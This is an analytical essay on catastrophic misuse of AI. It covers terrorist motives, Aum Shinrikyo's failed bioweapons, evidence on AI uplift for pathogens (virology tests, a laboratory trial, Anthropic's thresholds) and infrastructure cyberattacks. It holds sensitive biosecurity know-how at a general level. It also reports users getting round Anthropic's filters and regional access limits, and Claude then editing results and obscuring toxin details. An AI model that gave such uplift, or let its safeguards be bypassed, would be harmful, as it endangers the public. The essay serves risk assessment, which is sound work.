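Torres lists five types of agent that might deliberately cause an existential catastrophe: superintelligent AI, idiosyncratic individuals and groups, ecoterrorists, religious terrorists and rogue states. Superintelligent AI falls under misalignment unless people built it to be hostile.

The idiosyncratic actors have private grievances. Torres cites the two teenagers who killed 13 people at Columbine High School in Colorado in 1999, and whose bombs could have killed hundreds more if they had worked. Torres also cites Marvin Heemeyer, a Colorado welder who armoured a bulldozer after a long zoning dispute and demolished one building after another in his town in 2004. He apparently took care not to hurt anyone before he shot himself. Torres thinks somebody like him might try to destroy civilization without meaning to kill. Torres also thinks idiosyncratic actors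 are probably the type with the most potential members.

Most radical environmentalists are peaceful, including the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, which wants humanity to die out but rejects coercion. Exceptions include James Lee, who took hostages at the Discovery Channel's building near Washington in 2010 and demanded that people stop having children. Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", wanted to end industrial civilization but had no particular wish to end the species.

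Unlike nationalists or Marxists, some religious terrorists care more about the next world than this one. Even so, no notable group has sought both its own death and everyone else's. The 39 members of Heaven's Gate who died in 1997 believed that suicide would take them to a spacecraft, and they did not attack anyone else. Aum expected most of humanity to die but its own followers to survive.

Torres repeatedly asks whether such people would have pressed a "doomsday button", and answers that they probably would have. This is hard to know, because somebody who shoots classmates he hates might balk at killing his family and billions of strangers, and most violent people never face that choice. The cases show that hatred of society exists and that some people will die for it, but the number who would choose human extinction is very uncertain.

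Kallenborn and Ackerman describe three beliefs that could justify destroying humanity. The first, "cathartic utopianism", is the belief that a corrupt world must end so that a better one can begin. It is dangerous when believers think they must do the destroying themselves. The second, extreme environmentalism, treats humanity as a disease of the planet. One such group, RISE, planned to kill almost everyone and repopulate the Earth with a small circle of people it considered enlightened. The third, "strong negative utilitarianism", is the philosophical view that minimising suffering outweighs everything else. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out that its logical hero would be a "benevolent world-exploder", who ends all suffering by ending all life. No violent group has so far adopted this view as its programme.

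Kallenborn and Ackerman think it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's eight billion people want to exterminate humanity. They are somewhat reassured that a lone person can do much less than a team. A team needs a shared ideology, and very few ideologies call for everybody's death. Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual" is therefore less dangerous if its members can't find one another, though AI agents that did the work of accomplices would weaken this protection.

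The number of people with such motives may also grow. Torres expects climate change and the loss of species to produce more ecoterrorists and apocalyptic movements, because such movements tend to arise when people feel that their way of life is under threat and see no ordinary remedy. *Beyond Misuse*, an article in the counterterrorism journal *CTC Sentinel*, similarly argues that AI could upset labour markets and institutions, creating the conditions in which political violence has historically begun. This argument is theoretical, but if it is right, AI could increase the number of attackers as well as their abilities.

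### Three routes to extinction

Kallenborn and Ackerman also examine how terrorists could destroy humanity or cause civilization to collapse worldwide. The most obvious route is an attack, and they think engineered microorganisms are the only existing weapons with this potential that terrorists could plausibly make and use on their own. Human countermeasures and the natural limits on disease still make extinction very hard to achieve, and experts disagree on how far biotechnology will remove these obstacles. A hostile superintelligence or a swarm of self-copying microscopic machines would pose no danger until somebody invented it, but then the risk would jump.

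Terrorists could not plausibly obtain enough nuclear weapons to threaten everyone. They would have to provoke states that already have them into using them, either by interfering with military computer systems or by staging an attack that one nuclear power blamed on another. The plot would work only if tensions between rivals were already high and political leaders reacted exactly as the plotters hoped.

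In the second route, which Kallenborn and Ackerman call "existential spoilers", terrorists sabotage a measure that would have prevented a catastrophe. If an asteroid were on course for the Earth, somebody who wrecked the mission to deflect it could kill everyone without directly harming anyone. Modest skill might be enough, but the sabotage works only when another disaster is imminent. Disrupting a climate summit would achieve little, because governments could meet again a few weeks later.

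The third route, systemic harm, does not require anyone to want extinction. For example, after a biological attack that killed many people, frightened governments might restrict research so severely that scientists could not respond to a worse natural epidemic. Or a government might hastily deploy a dangerous AI system to find the attackers.

Across the three routes, attackers with less technical skill would tend to need more luck, and those with little skill would need an extraordinary chain of events. Since great skill and such luck are both rare, Kallenborn and Ackerman judge the likelihood that terrorism will cause existential harm, meaning extinction or global collapse, to be "extremely low", at least in the near to medium term, though they consider it theoretically possible. Their judgment does not cover smaller disasters. It rests on rough ratings of each route for motive, skill and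 dependence on circumstances, and they ask for more rigorous work to check it. They wrote in 2023, and named AI as one development that might lower the barriers considerably.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo grew out of a yoga studio that Chizuo Matsumoto, a partly blind practitioner of acupuncture and Chinese medicine, founded in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. He later took the name Shoko Asahara. He first taught that his followers could avert a coming apocalypse, then that they alone would survive it, and finally that they should hasten it. ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing* reports that he also hoped to overthrow the Japanese government.

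Aum Shinrikyo was rich and well staffed. At its peak, the cult claimed more than 10,000 followers in Japan and 30,000 in Russia and elsewhere. Its money came from donations, yoga classes and health food businesses, and its leader, Asahara, recruited his closest aides from among doctors, lawyers and scientists from leading universities. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, the cult controlled about two dozen properties in Japan and spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. Some of its projects were fantasy. Members searched Nikola Tesla's archive for an earthquake machine and bought land in Australia where they hoped to find uranium for a bomb.

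The cult's violence grew by stages. In 1988 a follower drowned by accident during a ritual, and Asahara had the body burned in secret. Members then killed the dead man's friend, who wanted to leave. In 1989 they killed a lawyer who opposed the cult, along with his wife and baby son. Bleek thinks these early crimes bound the inner circle together, since anyone who left would already be guilty of a serious crime. The cult turned to weapons of mass destruction after it ran for parliament in 1990 and won almost no votes.

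Aum made several attempts to spread biological agents in and around Tokyo between 1990 and 1993. Nobody is known to have fallen ill, not even the members who accidentally exposed themselves. The cult had more success with chemical weapons. In June 1994 it released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people. On the morning of 20 March 1995, five members released sarin in subway trains that converged on Tokyo's government district.

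Early reports usually put the Tokyo death toll at 13. A 14th victim died in 2020 after suffering long-term effects, and *Tokyo Sarin Attack Victims Remembered on 31st Anniversary*, from March 2026, lists 14 dead and more than 6,000 injured. ABC News reports that Aum killed 27 people in all, in more than a dozen attacks. Japan executed Asahara and 12 of his followers in 2018. The Tokyo death toll would have had to be about 70,000 times higher to reach the million deaths that the survey of AI experts used as its threshold for a catastrophe.

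### Why money and intent were not enough

Japanese investigators concentrated on the chemical weapons, which had killed people, and apparently never questioned the cult's leaders closely about the biological programme. A team under Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the US Navy, later did so in interviews and letters, some of them with members on death row. The team published its findings in *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), and Bleek, who had worked on the early stages of the project, summarised them.

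Aum most likely failed because it never had an organism capable of doing the harm it wanted. Bleek thinks the cult would probably have failed even with a dangerous one, because it would have struggled to produce the organism, its members would almost certainly have infected themselves, and its equipment for spreading it was crude. An adviser who solved only one of these problems would have left the cult with the others.

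Much of what Aum lacked was tacit knowledge. The head of its biological programme had studied veterinary medicine and done doctoral work on viruses, but he had little practical experience with bacteria. Danzig said at the launch of the study that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a trained person can make chemical weapons by following a recipe (CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011)). The cult could not quickly buy practical experience while it had to hide what it was doing.

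Aum's weapons program was also badly run. Asahara changed direction on a whim, and his scientists went into mass production without any evidence that their product was dangerous. A more patient group might get further with the same resources, so the case is only a rough guide to how hard such weapons are for others to make. Asahara himself concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

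The police left the cult free to keep trying for years despite its failures. When neighbours complained in 1993 about a foul smell and a jelly-like substance falling near one of its buildings, officers took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. A lawyer for the victims told ABC News that a competent investigation of the earlier crimes could have prevented the attack.

### The sceptical case from terrorism studies

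Aum was unusual in wanting exotic weapons. Byman and Subrahmanian describe most terrorist groups as conservative organisations that are short of money and under constant pressure from the police. If a new kind of bomb fails, it wastes scarce resources and embarrasses the group, and testing it may attract informers and surveillance. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80 per cent of terrorist attacks in the last decade, because they are cheap, familiar and frightening enough.

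Terrorists adopt technology once others have shown that it works. The attacks of 11 September 2001 combined two old methods, hijacking and suicide attack, in a new way. At its height, the Islamic State used social media better than most governments did. Terrorists have taken up new means of communication early, because they want publicity, but have been slower to adopt new weapons.

Political aims also restrain terrorist groups. Even a group as brutal as the Islamic State has supporters it doesn't want to kill, and an epidemic would reach them too. Byman and Subrahmanian conclude that most terrorist organisations have had little interest in mass-casualty biological attacks. Al-Qaeda was an exception, but its research in the 1990s and early 2000s never gave it a serious capability to carry one out.

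Officials have overestimated such dangers before. President Obama warned in 2009 that terrorists might cause mass disruption with a few keystrokes, yet by the spring of 2026 researchers had not confidently attributed any destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation. Over the same period, terrorists killed people with knives and vehicles. Exaggeration can also do harm. The fear that terrorists would obtain weapons of mass destruction was a major part of the case for invading Iraq in 2003, and an agency that prepares for an imagined attack has less money and attention for ordinary ones.

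Many of the feared uses of AI are still hypothetical too. Byman and Subrahmanian expect its effects on terrorism to be cumulative rather than revolutionary. They expect it to make less capable attackers modestly more competent and to have larger effects on propaganda and recruitment. A chatbot can organise information and suggest solutions to a problem, but it can't create trust between accomplices, and many attackers fail through stress, inexperience or poor logistics.

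This is strong evidence about what typical terrorists will do with AI, but weaker evidence about the few who have no supporters to lose. Byman and Subrahmanian say the bigger biological danger comes from cults and nihilistic individuals who want mass death or the end of the world. The FBI now has a category for some of them, "nihilistic violent extremists", who commit crimes mainly out of hatred of society and a desire to see it collapse.

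### When one success is enough

A long record of failure is poor reassurance if a single success would be a catastrophe. Suppose one group with Aum's intent and resources appears every 30 years, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe. The risk over a century is about 3 per cent. If better tools raised each group's chance to 1 in 10, the risk would rise to about 28 per cent, even if such groups became no more common. These numbers are invented, but they show how a sceptic can be right about nearly all terrorists and still underestimate their combined danger.

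Persistence also matters. Aum kept going after repeated failures, and Bleek infers that a failed attack may be a sign of worse to come. If ten attempts each had an independent 5 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 40 per cent. But Aum's attempts were not independent. If it never had a dangerous organism, repeating the attack a hundred times would have achieved nothing. Outside advice is most valuable to such a group, because it might reveal a mistake the group would otherwise keep making.

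Danzig's team compared the situation to Russian roulette, in which most chambers of the gun are empty but some are loaded (CNAS (2011)). The comparison assumes that at least one attacker could succeed. Private actors have already carried out attacks that killed dozens or thousands of people, but no one has shown that a small group could devastate civilization. Whether one could depends mostly on biology and computer security.

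### The nearer danger

Some analysts think this attention to rare disasters leads AI companies to neglect more likely ones. In *Overlooking the obvious*, a September 2026 opinion piece in Breaking Defense, Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argues that terrorists will most probably use AI to improve attacks with guns and explosives, which already kill thousands of people a year.

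Brobst compares pairs of attacks. By his count, the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing killed five people and the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing killed 168, while the 2015 San Bernardino shooting killed 14 and the Islamic State's attacks in Paris that year killed 130. He attributes most of the difference within each pair to knowledge, planning and logistics, which AI could help with. But he doesn't separate these from other causes, such as the number of attackers in Paris. The Oklahoma City bombers also learned what they needed from military training and books, without chatbots.

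Evidence that attackers consult AI is growing. American police described a bombing in Las Vegas in January 2025 as the first known case of someone using ChatGPT to help build an explosive device. A school shooter in Canada allegedly consulted ChatGPT before an attack in February 2026. The Islamic State has given its supporters a guide to AI tools, and a study of the Nigerian group Boko Haram found that the group used AI to plan attacks and solve problems with weapons. According to CSIS, Indian investigators say that the main suspect in a bombing in Delhi in November 2025 learned from YouTube and ChatGPT.

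These cases establish use but not uplift, which is how much a tool raises an attacker's chance of success over what other available tools allow. The Delhi suspect might have managed with videos alone. But even a small uplift can cause harm, because conventional attacks need no scientific breakthrough and a slightly more competent attacker may kill several more people. Uplift would probably cause the most additional deaths where a capable group already attacks often, as Boko Haram does in Nigeria.

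## Could AI help someone cause a man-made pandemic?

Many specialists worry more about an engineered pandemic than any other misuse of AI, because it is the clearest way for a small group to kill on a global scale. AI models already answer hard practical questions in virology better than the average virologist. But in the one large experiment that put beginners in a laboratory, access to AI didn't significantly increase the number who completed the work. Nobody has published a working AI-designed human pathogen.

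### Why biology leads most lists

Unlike a bomb, a contagious pathogen makes more of itself in every person it infects. If each infected person passes it to two others, a single case leads to about a million new cases in the twentieth round of infection. Growth slows as people become immune, avoid one another or get vaccinated. The size of the outbreak depends on the pathogen and society's response, and hardly at all on how much the attacker released.

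AI could make this danger worse in two ways. It could let more people produce known pathogens, and it could make possible a pathogen worse than any that nature has produced. Analysts at the Belfer Center, who make a similar distinction, regard lower barriers for inexperienced people as the most immediate risk and AI-assisted pathogen design as the long-term risk with the gravest consequences.

The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed between 1 and 5 per cent of humanity, and Covid-19 killed well under 1 per cent. Both killed many millions of people, but neither came near Bostrom's 15 per cent threshold for civilizational devastation. Wider access to known pathogens would therefore mainly raise the chance of a mass-casualty disaster. Civilizational devastation would probably require a worse pathogen than those of the last century, or several pathogens at once.

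### The obstacles, and which tools might lower them

Someone who wanted to start a pandemic would have to know what to make and how, obtain materials and equipment, make the organism in a laboratory, and release it in a way that let it spread. Aum Shinrikyo had money and scientists but most likely never produced a dangerous organism.

A chatbot can explain published science and suggest why an experiment failed. A biological design tool is a model trained on proteins or genetic sequences instead of ordinary text. It predicts what a molecule will do or proposes new molecules. In an automated laboratory, software plans experiments and robots carry them out.

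| Obstacle | Chatbot | Biological design tool | Automated laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Large help | Help for people who can interpret the output | Little help |
| Materials | Advice only | Little help | Little help, and the laboratory itself is hard to obtain |
| Laboratory skill | Help with planning and troubleshooting | Little help | Could replace some manual work |
| Release | Advice only | Little help | Little help |

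AI and robots have begun to help with biology experiments, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews several examples. One system combined AI models with a two-armed robot to grow cells about as well as a person does. In another project, an AI model wrote a program directing a robot that correctly assembled pieces of DNA in three experiments. Junior researchers have also edited genes successfully with an AI system that planned the work. These were legitimate projects in well-equipped institutions, and someone hiding from the police would struggle to reproduce those conditions.

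The danger depends on how many obstacles AI lowers, as an invented example shows. Suppose an attacker has a 1 in 5 chance of overcoming each of the four obstacles, and that these chances are independent. The attacker then has a 1 in 625 chance of overcoming all of them. A tool that completely removed the knowledge obstacle would raise this to 1 in 125, which is five times as high but still below 1 per cent. If another tool then removed the need for laboratory skill, the chance would rise to 1 in 25. Removing each further obstacle increases the chance by more than removing the one before, so early tests that find little effect may be a poor guide to what happens once several tools are used together.

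How much AI helps also depends on who uses it. Chan and colleagues expect lone actors to gain mainly information and help with problems, while organised groups can combine that help with skilled members and equipment. States already have most of what they need, so AI improves their chances proportionally less, though even a modest improvement in a state's chances could matter more. People with some university training in biology may gain more than complete beginners, because they can ask more precise questions and spot bad answers.

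Biological design tools are widely available. One survey cited by Chan and colleagues found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. It covered 57 of the most advanced in detail, and 61.5 per cent of the tools classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. The survey found no link between how useful a tool might be for misuse and how tightly its makers controlled it.

### Tests of knowledge and planning

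The worry about chatbots became prominent after a classroom exercise at MIT in 2023. Within an hour, chatbots had given students the names of possible pandemic pathogens and suggested ways to acquire them. Much of this information was already public, so the exercise didn't show that the chatbots helped more than a search engine would have.

Later studies compared people who had AI with people who had only the internet. In an OpenAI study of 100 participants, GPT-4 made answers about creating biological threats at most slightly more accurate, and the difference was not statistically significant. RAND researchers asked teams to plan attacks on paper and found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. But GPT-4 is several generations old, and newer tests of knowledge have given more worrying results.

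The best-known test is the Virology Capabilities Test of 2025. Virologists wrote and reviewed its questions, which cover laboratory methods and failed experiments but exclude explicitly hazardous material. According to Chan and colleagues, the leading model answered 43.8 per cent correctly, while virologists answering within their own specialties scored 22.1 per cent. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a version with 279 questions, 172 of which require interpreting images. Experts scored 21.1 per cent on the text-only questions.

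The low human scores suggest that the questions draw on experience that even specialists often lack. A model that answers them correctly has probably learned some of what people usually learn by working in a lab. But the test provides a precise question in technical language, whereas a beginner whose experiment has failed may not know what to ask.

Chan and colleagues (2026) gave beginners eight sets of biosecurity-related tasks that they could do entirely at a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet. Together with the test results, this is good evidence that AI now lowers the knowledge obstacle. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) goes further and claims that AI shortens work that once required years of expertise and expensive laboratories. The evidence for this is much stronger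 for computer work than for work with living organisms.

### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far of whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked.

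The participants worked for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They had a fully equipped laboratory, but the only training they received was in safety. Their five tasks stood in for the stages of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, and ranged from measuring liquids accurately to growing human cells and producing a type of virus used as a carrier in gene therapy. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

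The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed them (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). This gives no sign that AI helped beginners to finish, but so few people succeeded in either group that the trial could easily have missed an effect. If AI had raised the success rate from about 7 per cent to 12 per cent, roughly doubling the odds, the trial would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting it.

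Several secondary results favoured AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant (79.7 per cent compared with 62.5 per cent). The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. The researchers divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for all but one of these, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group reached the step.

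Hong and colleagues then combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI would make a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 per cent credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore make beginners slightly less likely to succeed, or more than double their chance of success, but a much larger effect is unlikely. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial had produced few successes, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome.

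Records of participants' work suggest why AI helped so little. It gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often proposed the wrong DNA sequences and chemicals for a task that involved joining pieces of DNA. People with AI requested materials sooner than people without it, but were no more likely to request the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos can show careful laboratory work. Between the second and eighth weeks, AI users grew less confident that the models were helping, while the other group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

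Experts and experienced forecasters had expected AI to help beginners much more than it did. In a companion survey, they predicted that 27 per cent of the AI group and 12 per cent of the internet group would complete the core tasks. They also overestimated how well beginners would do overall.

The trial could understate the current risk. It used models from mid-2025, and newer ones are much more capable. Participants received only four hours of training in using AI, and 40 per cent of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. A real attacker might also keep trying for longer than the trial's eight weeks.

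In other ways, the trial was easier than a real attempt would be. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and the models ran without the automatic filters that normally block dangerous questions. Participants did the tasks separately and never had to combine them into a complete project. Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. No laboratory trial of beginners using 2026 models appears to have been published, so the size of the effect today is unknown.

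### Does tacit knowledge protect us?

Many sceptics argue that tacit knowledge is an obstacle AI can't remove. Brent and McKelvey's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND, 2025) argues that this confidence is misplaced. Their main historical case is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work to build a bomb. They also point to past efforts to write down the steps of demanding biological work, which suggest that more of the skill can be put into words than people assume. They fear that safety tests based on a mistaken idea of tacit knowledge give false reassurance.

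According to Chan and colleagues, Brent and McKelvey also show that AI models can accurately guide a user through recreating a known virus. Brent and McKelvey first published their argument in June 2025 and discussed models even older than those in the laboratory trial, so it isn't a reply to the trial's results.

The bomber's success is a limited precedent, because he worked with chemicals, which Danzig's team thought took less practice to work with than bacteria. But the trial gives some support to Brent and McKelvey's view. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult, because it requires clean technique and judging by eye whether cells are healthy, skills people usually learn from a mentor. More than half the internet group learned to do it on their own, though nearly everyone failed at the later tasks.

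Tacit knowledge seems to protect some steps much better than others. A beginner may be unable to follow even accurate instructions, and Hong and colleagues suggest that a beginner may also lack the knowledge to notice when a model is wrong. If newer models make fewer mistakes, this second problem will shrink even if users learn nothing.

A more sceptical review, co-written by Sara Hooker, then at Cohere, found that most research on AI and biological risk was immature and often speculative. It concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk. Cohere sells AI models, so it has an interest in that conclusion. The review also predates the trial and the 2026 study of computer tasks, but the evidence on laboratory work is still thin.

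### Could AI make the worst case worse?

Most studies of chatbots concern access to biological knowledge. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a report by the National Academies, the main scientific advisory body in the United States, instead examines biological design tools and excludes general chatbots. It concluded that these tools could not yet design from scratch a transmissible agent capable of causing an epidemic, which is a much harder problem than designing a toxic molecule.

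A pathogen's ability to spread and cause disease depends on many molecules interacting with one another and with the infected person's body, and evolution constantly changes these molecules. An AI model can learn to predict these effects only from large amounts of reliable data, which do not exist. Some models can predict a single trait, such as whether a virus variant will escape antibodies, but a pandemic pathogen needs many traits to work together.

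Since then, researchers have used AI models to write whole genomes based on a small, well-studied virus that infects bacteria, and 16 of the resulting viruses worked, according to Chan and colleagues. Such viruses can't infect people and may be useful in medicine. The designs stayed fairly close to known sequences, according to later work. But the experiment showed that AI can propose a complete working genome, not just a single protein.

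Chan and colleagues list what AI would have to achieve before it could design a pandemic pathogen. A model that can improve an existing protein may still be unable to design a gene, and a whole genome written by a model may not produce a living organism. Even a living organism with a new genome may be harmless. They found no published study in which researchers had confirmed that a new human pathogen designed by AI worked. But they think the barriers are falling, as laboratories increasingly feed experimental results back into the models that propose the next design.

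The most harm that AI could eventually enable is therefore uncertain. Experts discussed this problem at a 2025 workshop in Paris that RAND helped to organise. RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* notes that scientists and policymakers poorly understand the "ceiling of harm" in biology.

Another RAND team, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician who were all sceptical about predictions of doom, asked whether AI could cause human extinction. They looked at nuclear war, pathogens and climate change and, as one of them wrote in Scientific American, judged extinction very hard to bring about, though not completely impossible. According to a passage from the study quoted by The Sociable, extinction would be implausible unless somebody deliberately sought it, and even then that person would face "significant constraints". The team considered only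 the death of everyone, so its conclusion doesn't apply to a pandemic that kills 15 per cent of people.

RAND's publications conflict less than they first appear to, because a pathogen could be within reach of more people, as Brent and McKelvey argue, and still fall far short of killing everybody. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), another RAND report from August 2026 treats AI-enabled biological weapons as a potentially catastrophic but manageable risk.

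### When AI gets in the attacker's way

AI can also be a poor investment for an attacker. *Violet Teaming in Practice* (Batalis, Connors and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from Georgetown University, Texas A&M and elsewhere, describes a workshop on hypothetical AI tools for biosurveillance, the continuous monitoring of people and the environment for signs of disease. Small groups of biologists, AI specialists and security experts first proposed useful tools, then played a well-funded group planning a biological attack and decided whether the same tools were worth acquiring.

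They found the AI tools of little use for designing a harmful agent. The plans they imagined were slower and more complicated with AI than with simpler methods. They saw more danger in attacks on the disease surveillance system, such as using false data to set off alarms and distract officials from a real outbreak.

This evidence is narrow because the participants discussed imaginary tools rather than testing chatbots or existing design models. Monitoring for disease is also very different from creating it. Still, the exercise is useful evidence against assuming that any AI tool for biology must help an attacker. A malicious group that can use a pathogen found in nature may not need an elaborate design.

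### Anthropic's two thresholds

AI companies have to decide how to release a model before anyone knows exactly how much it would help an attacker. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which correspond roughly to the questions of access and ceiling:

- CB-1 concerns known weapons. Anthropic's risk reports describe this threat as "non-novel" weapons production. The main fear is that a model would give people with limited expertise substantial help in making something that experts could already make.
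- CB-2 concerns novel weapons. The fear here is that a model would help capable, well-resourced groups to create something with worse effects than existing threats.

A model could cross CB-1 without crossing CB-2, since explaining known science to a beginner is easier than helping an expert go beyond it. The distinction also affects which safeguards make sense, because a filter can screen for questions about known weapons, but nobody can list in advance every question that might lead to a new one.

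Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that tests of the company's Claude models from 2025 clearly showed they could not give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous research. The company can no longer give that assurance about its current models, and it has restricted a wide range of biological questions on the most capable ones. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed the CB-2 threshold.

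These positions are compatible because a model could speed up an expert's work without making a new class of weapon possible. But distinguishing the two takes judgement, and Anthropic is assessing its own product. Other companies have acted on similar uncertainty. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they couldn't rule out meaningful help to beginners. That uncertainty doesn't establish that the models could give such help, and the laboratory trial suggests that models of that period probably gave beginners only modest help.

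### Five cases of ambiguous research

Tests of what a model can do don't show whether anybody uses it to prepare a weapon. In September 2026 Anthropic published five case studies of biological research that it considered worrying. It believed it was the first company to release such evidence from its own platform. It withheld the names of the institutions and countries, and did not claim that the scientists intended harm.

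The users were in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models, but reached them anyway:

- In May 2026 a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered a naturally occurring virus in ways that affected its spread and its ability to escape immunity. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but the work was to take place at a military research institute. Anthropic banned the accounts, but later found that the research had continued and that Claude had helped to edit its written results.
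- A researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how an animal virus adapts to mammals. The plan was at an early stage and involved genetic changes that might affect spread through the air. Filters kept the conversations on Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged that the help was limited and mostly clerical.
- Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistics. The project concerned how a family of viruses disables the body's defences. Its stated approach was to weaken a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen it.
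- A researcher with state support built a catalogue of animal venoms and a system for designing related molecules. The declared aim was to find painkillers and other medicines, although some of the molecules could paralyse.
- Another researcher redesigned toxins by computer for a national research programme and asked Claude to keep their identities vague in progress reports.

The toxins in the last two cases can't spread from person to person, so neither project could start a pandemic. Anthropic's filters let most of that work through by design, because they target known weapons with catastrophic potential rather than every molecule that might be harmful.

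All five projects also have innocent explanations. Scientists alter viruses to recognise dangerous changes early, and botulinum toxin, which several countries once pursued as a weapon, now treats migraine. A researcher might keep details vague to protect a discovery from competitors. Even the people doing the work may not know its purpose. The Soviet Union's secret weapons organisation, Biopreparat, employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed their work was basic research or defensive.

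Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial. It found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company takes its evidence as a sign that state-linked researchers want to use American AI for dual-use work, not that an attack is imminent. That reading seems fair, but outsiders can't check the conversations, and Anthropic uses these cases to argue for the kind of vetted access it wants to offer.

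The cases provide little evidence about whether AI gives beginners dangerous skills, because the users were working scientists, some of whom apparently had suitable laboratories. They are more relevant to states and large institutions, which already have the expertise and equipment and for which AI mainly saves time. None of the cases establishes that Claude made a pathogen more dangerous.

### Why chemical weapons have a smaller reach

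AI may help more with chemical weapons than with biological ones, because the design problem is simpler. Chan and colleagues recount how a model built for drug discovery proposed tens of thousands of potentially toxic molecules within hours, including known weapons and new compounds. Most were only predictions, and someone would still have to make and test each one. Chemicals also don't reproduce, so an attacker who wants to kill ten times as many people generally needs much more of the chemical or a much better way to spread it, and a larger operation is harder to hide. In the First World War, major industrial powers used poison gas for more than three years, and by common estimates it killed about 90,000 people. AI could make attacks like Aum Shinrikyo's more frequent or deadlier, but a chemical attack that devastated civilization would need industrial production and delivery on a scale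 that probably only a state could manage.

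## Could AI-driven cyberattacks bring down a society?

AI has made it faster and cheaper to break into computer networks, and in government tests the best models can now take over a well-protected network without human help. But to bring down a society, an attacker would have to stop many essential services at once and keep them stopped for longer than people need to repair them or find a way round the damage. No cyberattack has come close to that. A cyberattack could more plausibly lead to a global catastrophe by helping to start a nuclear war.

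### What an attacker would have to achieve

To cut off electricity, water or fuel, an attacker first has to get into the operator's computer network. Office computers are usually the easiest way in, but the machines that open valves and switch circuits are often on a separate network and work differently. An attacker who reaches them must then interrupt the service and keep the staff from restoring it.

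Sometimes the victim's response to a cyberattack adds to the disruption. In May 2021 criminals attacked the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carried almost half the fuel used on the American East Coast. The company shut down the pipeline to stop the attack from spreading. Many petrol stations ran dry, but fuel was flowing again within a week.

A simple formula shows why repair time matters so much. Suppose a service runs normally for an average of U days between successful attacks and takes an average of D days to restore after each one. The share of the time that it is out of action is

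D ÷ (U + D)

If a service runs for 30 days between attacks, the results are:

| Time to restore the service | Share of the time out of action |
|---|---|
| 6 hours | 0.8% |
| 10 days | 25% |
| 1 year | 92% |

When repairs take hours, even very frequent attacks have limited effect. A service that ran for only 3 days between attacks instead of 30, and took six hours to restore each time, would still work 92 per cent of the time. The formula also favours the attacker by assuming that operators never learn to keep the attacker out. Physical damage is a greater danger because it can take much longer to repair. Large power transformers can weigh hundreds of tonnes, manufacturers build them to order, and a replacement may take a year or more to arrive.

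The failures also have to coincide. When one region loses power, its neighbours can send electricity, engineers and food, but they have little to spare if they are in trouble too. Some failures cause others. Phone networks need electricity, for example, and engineers need to talk to one another to restart a power grid. Backup batteries and generators last for hours or days, and an outage becomes much more dangerous once they run out.

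A fault in widely used software can disable many organizations at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. This was an accident, and nearly all the computers were working again within about ten days. An attacker who sent out a malicious update in the same way could also have erased data, which would have slowed recovery.

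### NotPetya and the attacks on Ukraine's power grid

The best historical evidence comes from three attacks on Ukraine. In 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over a series of attacks that included all three.

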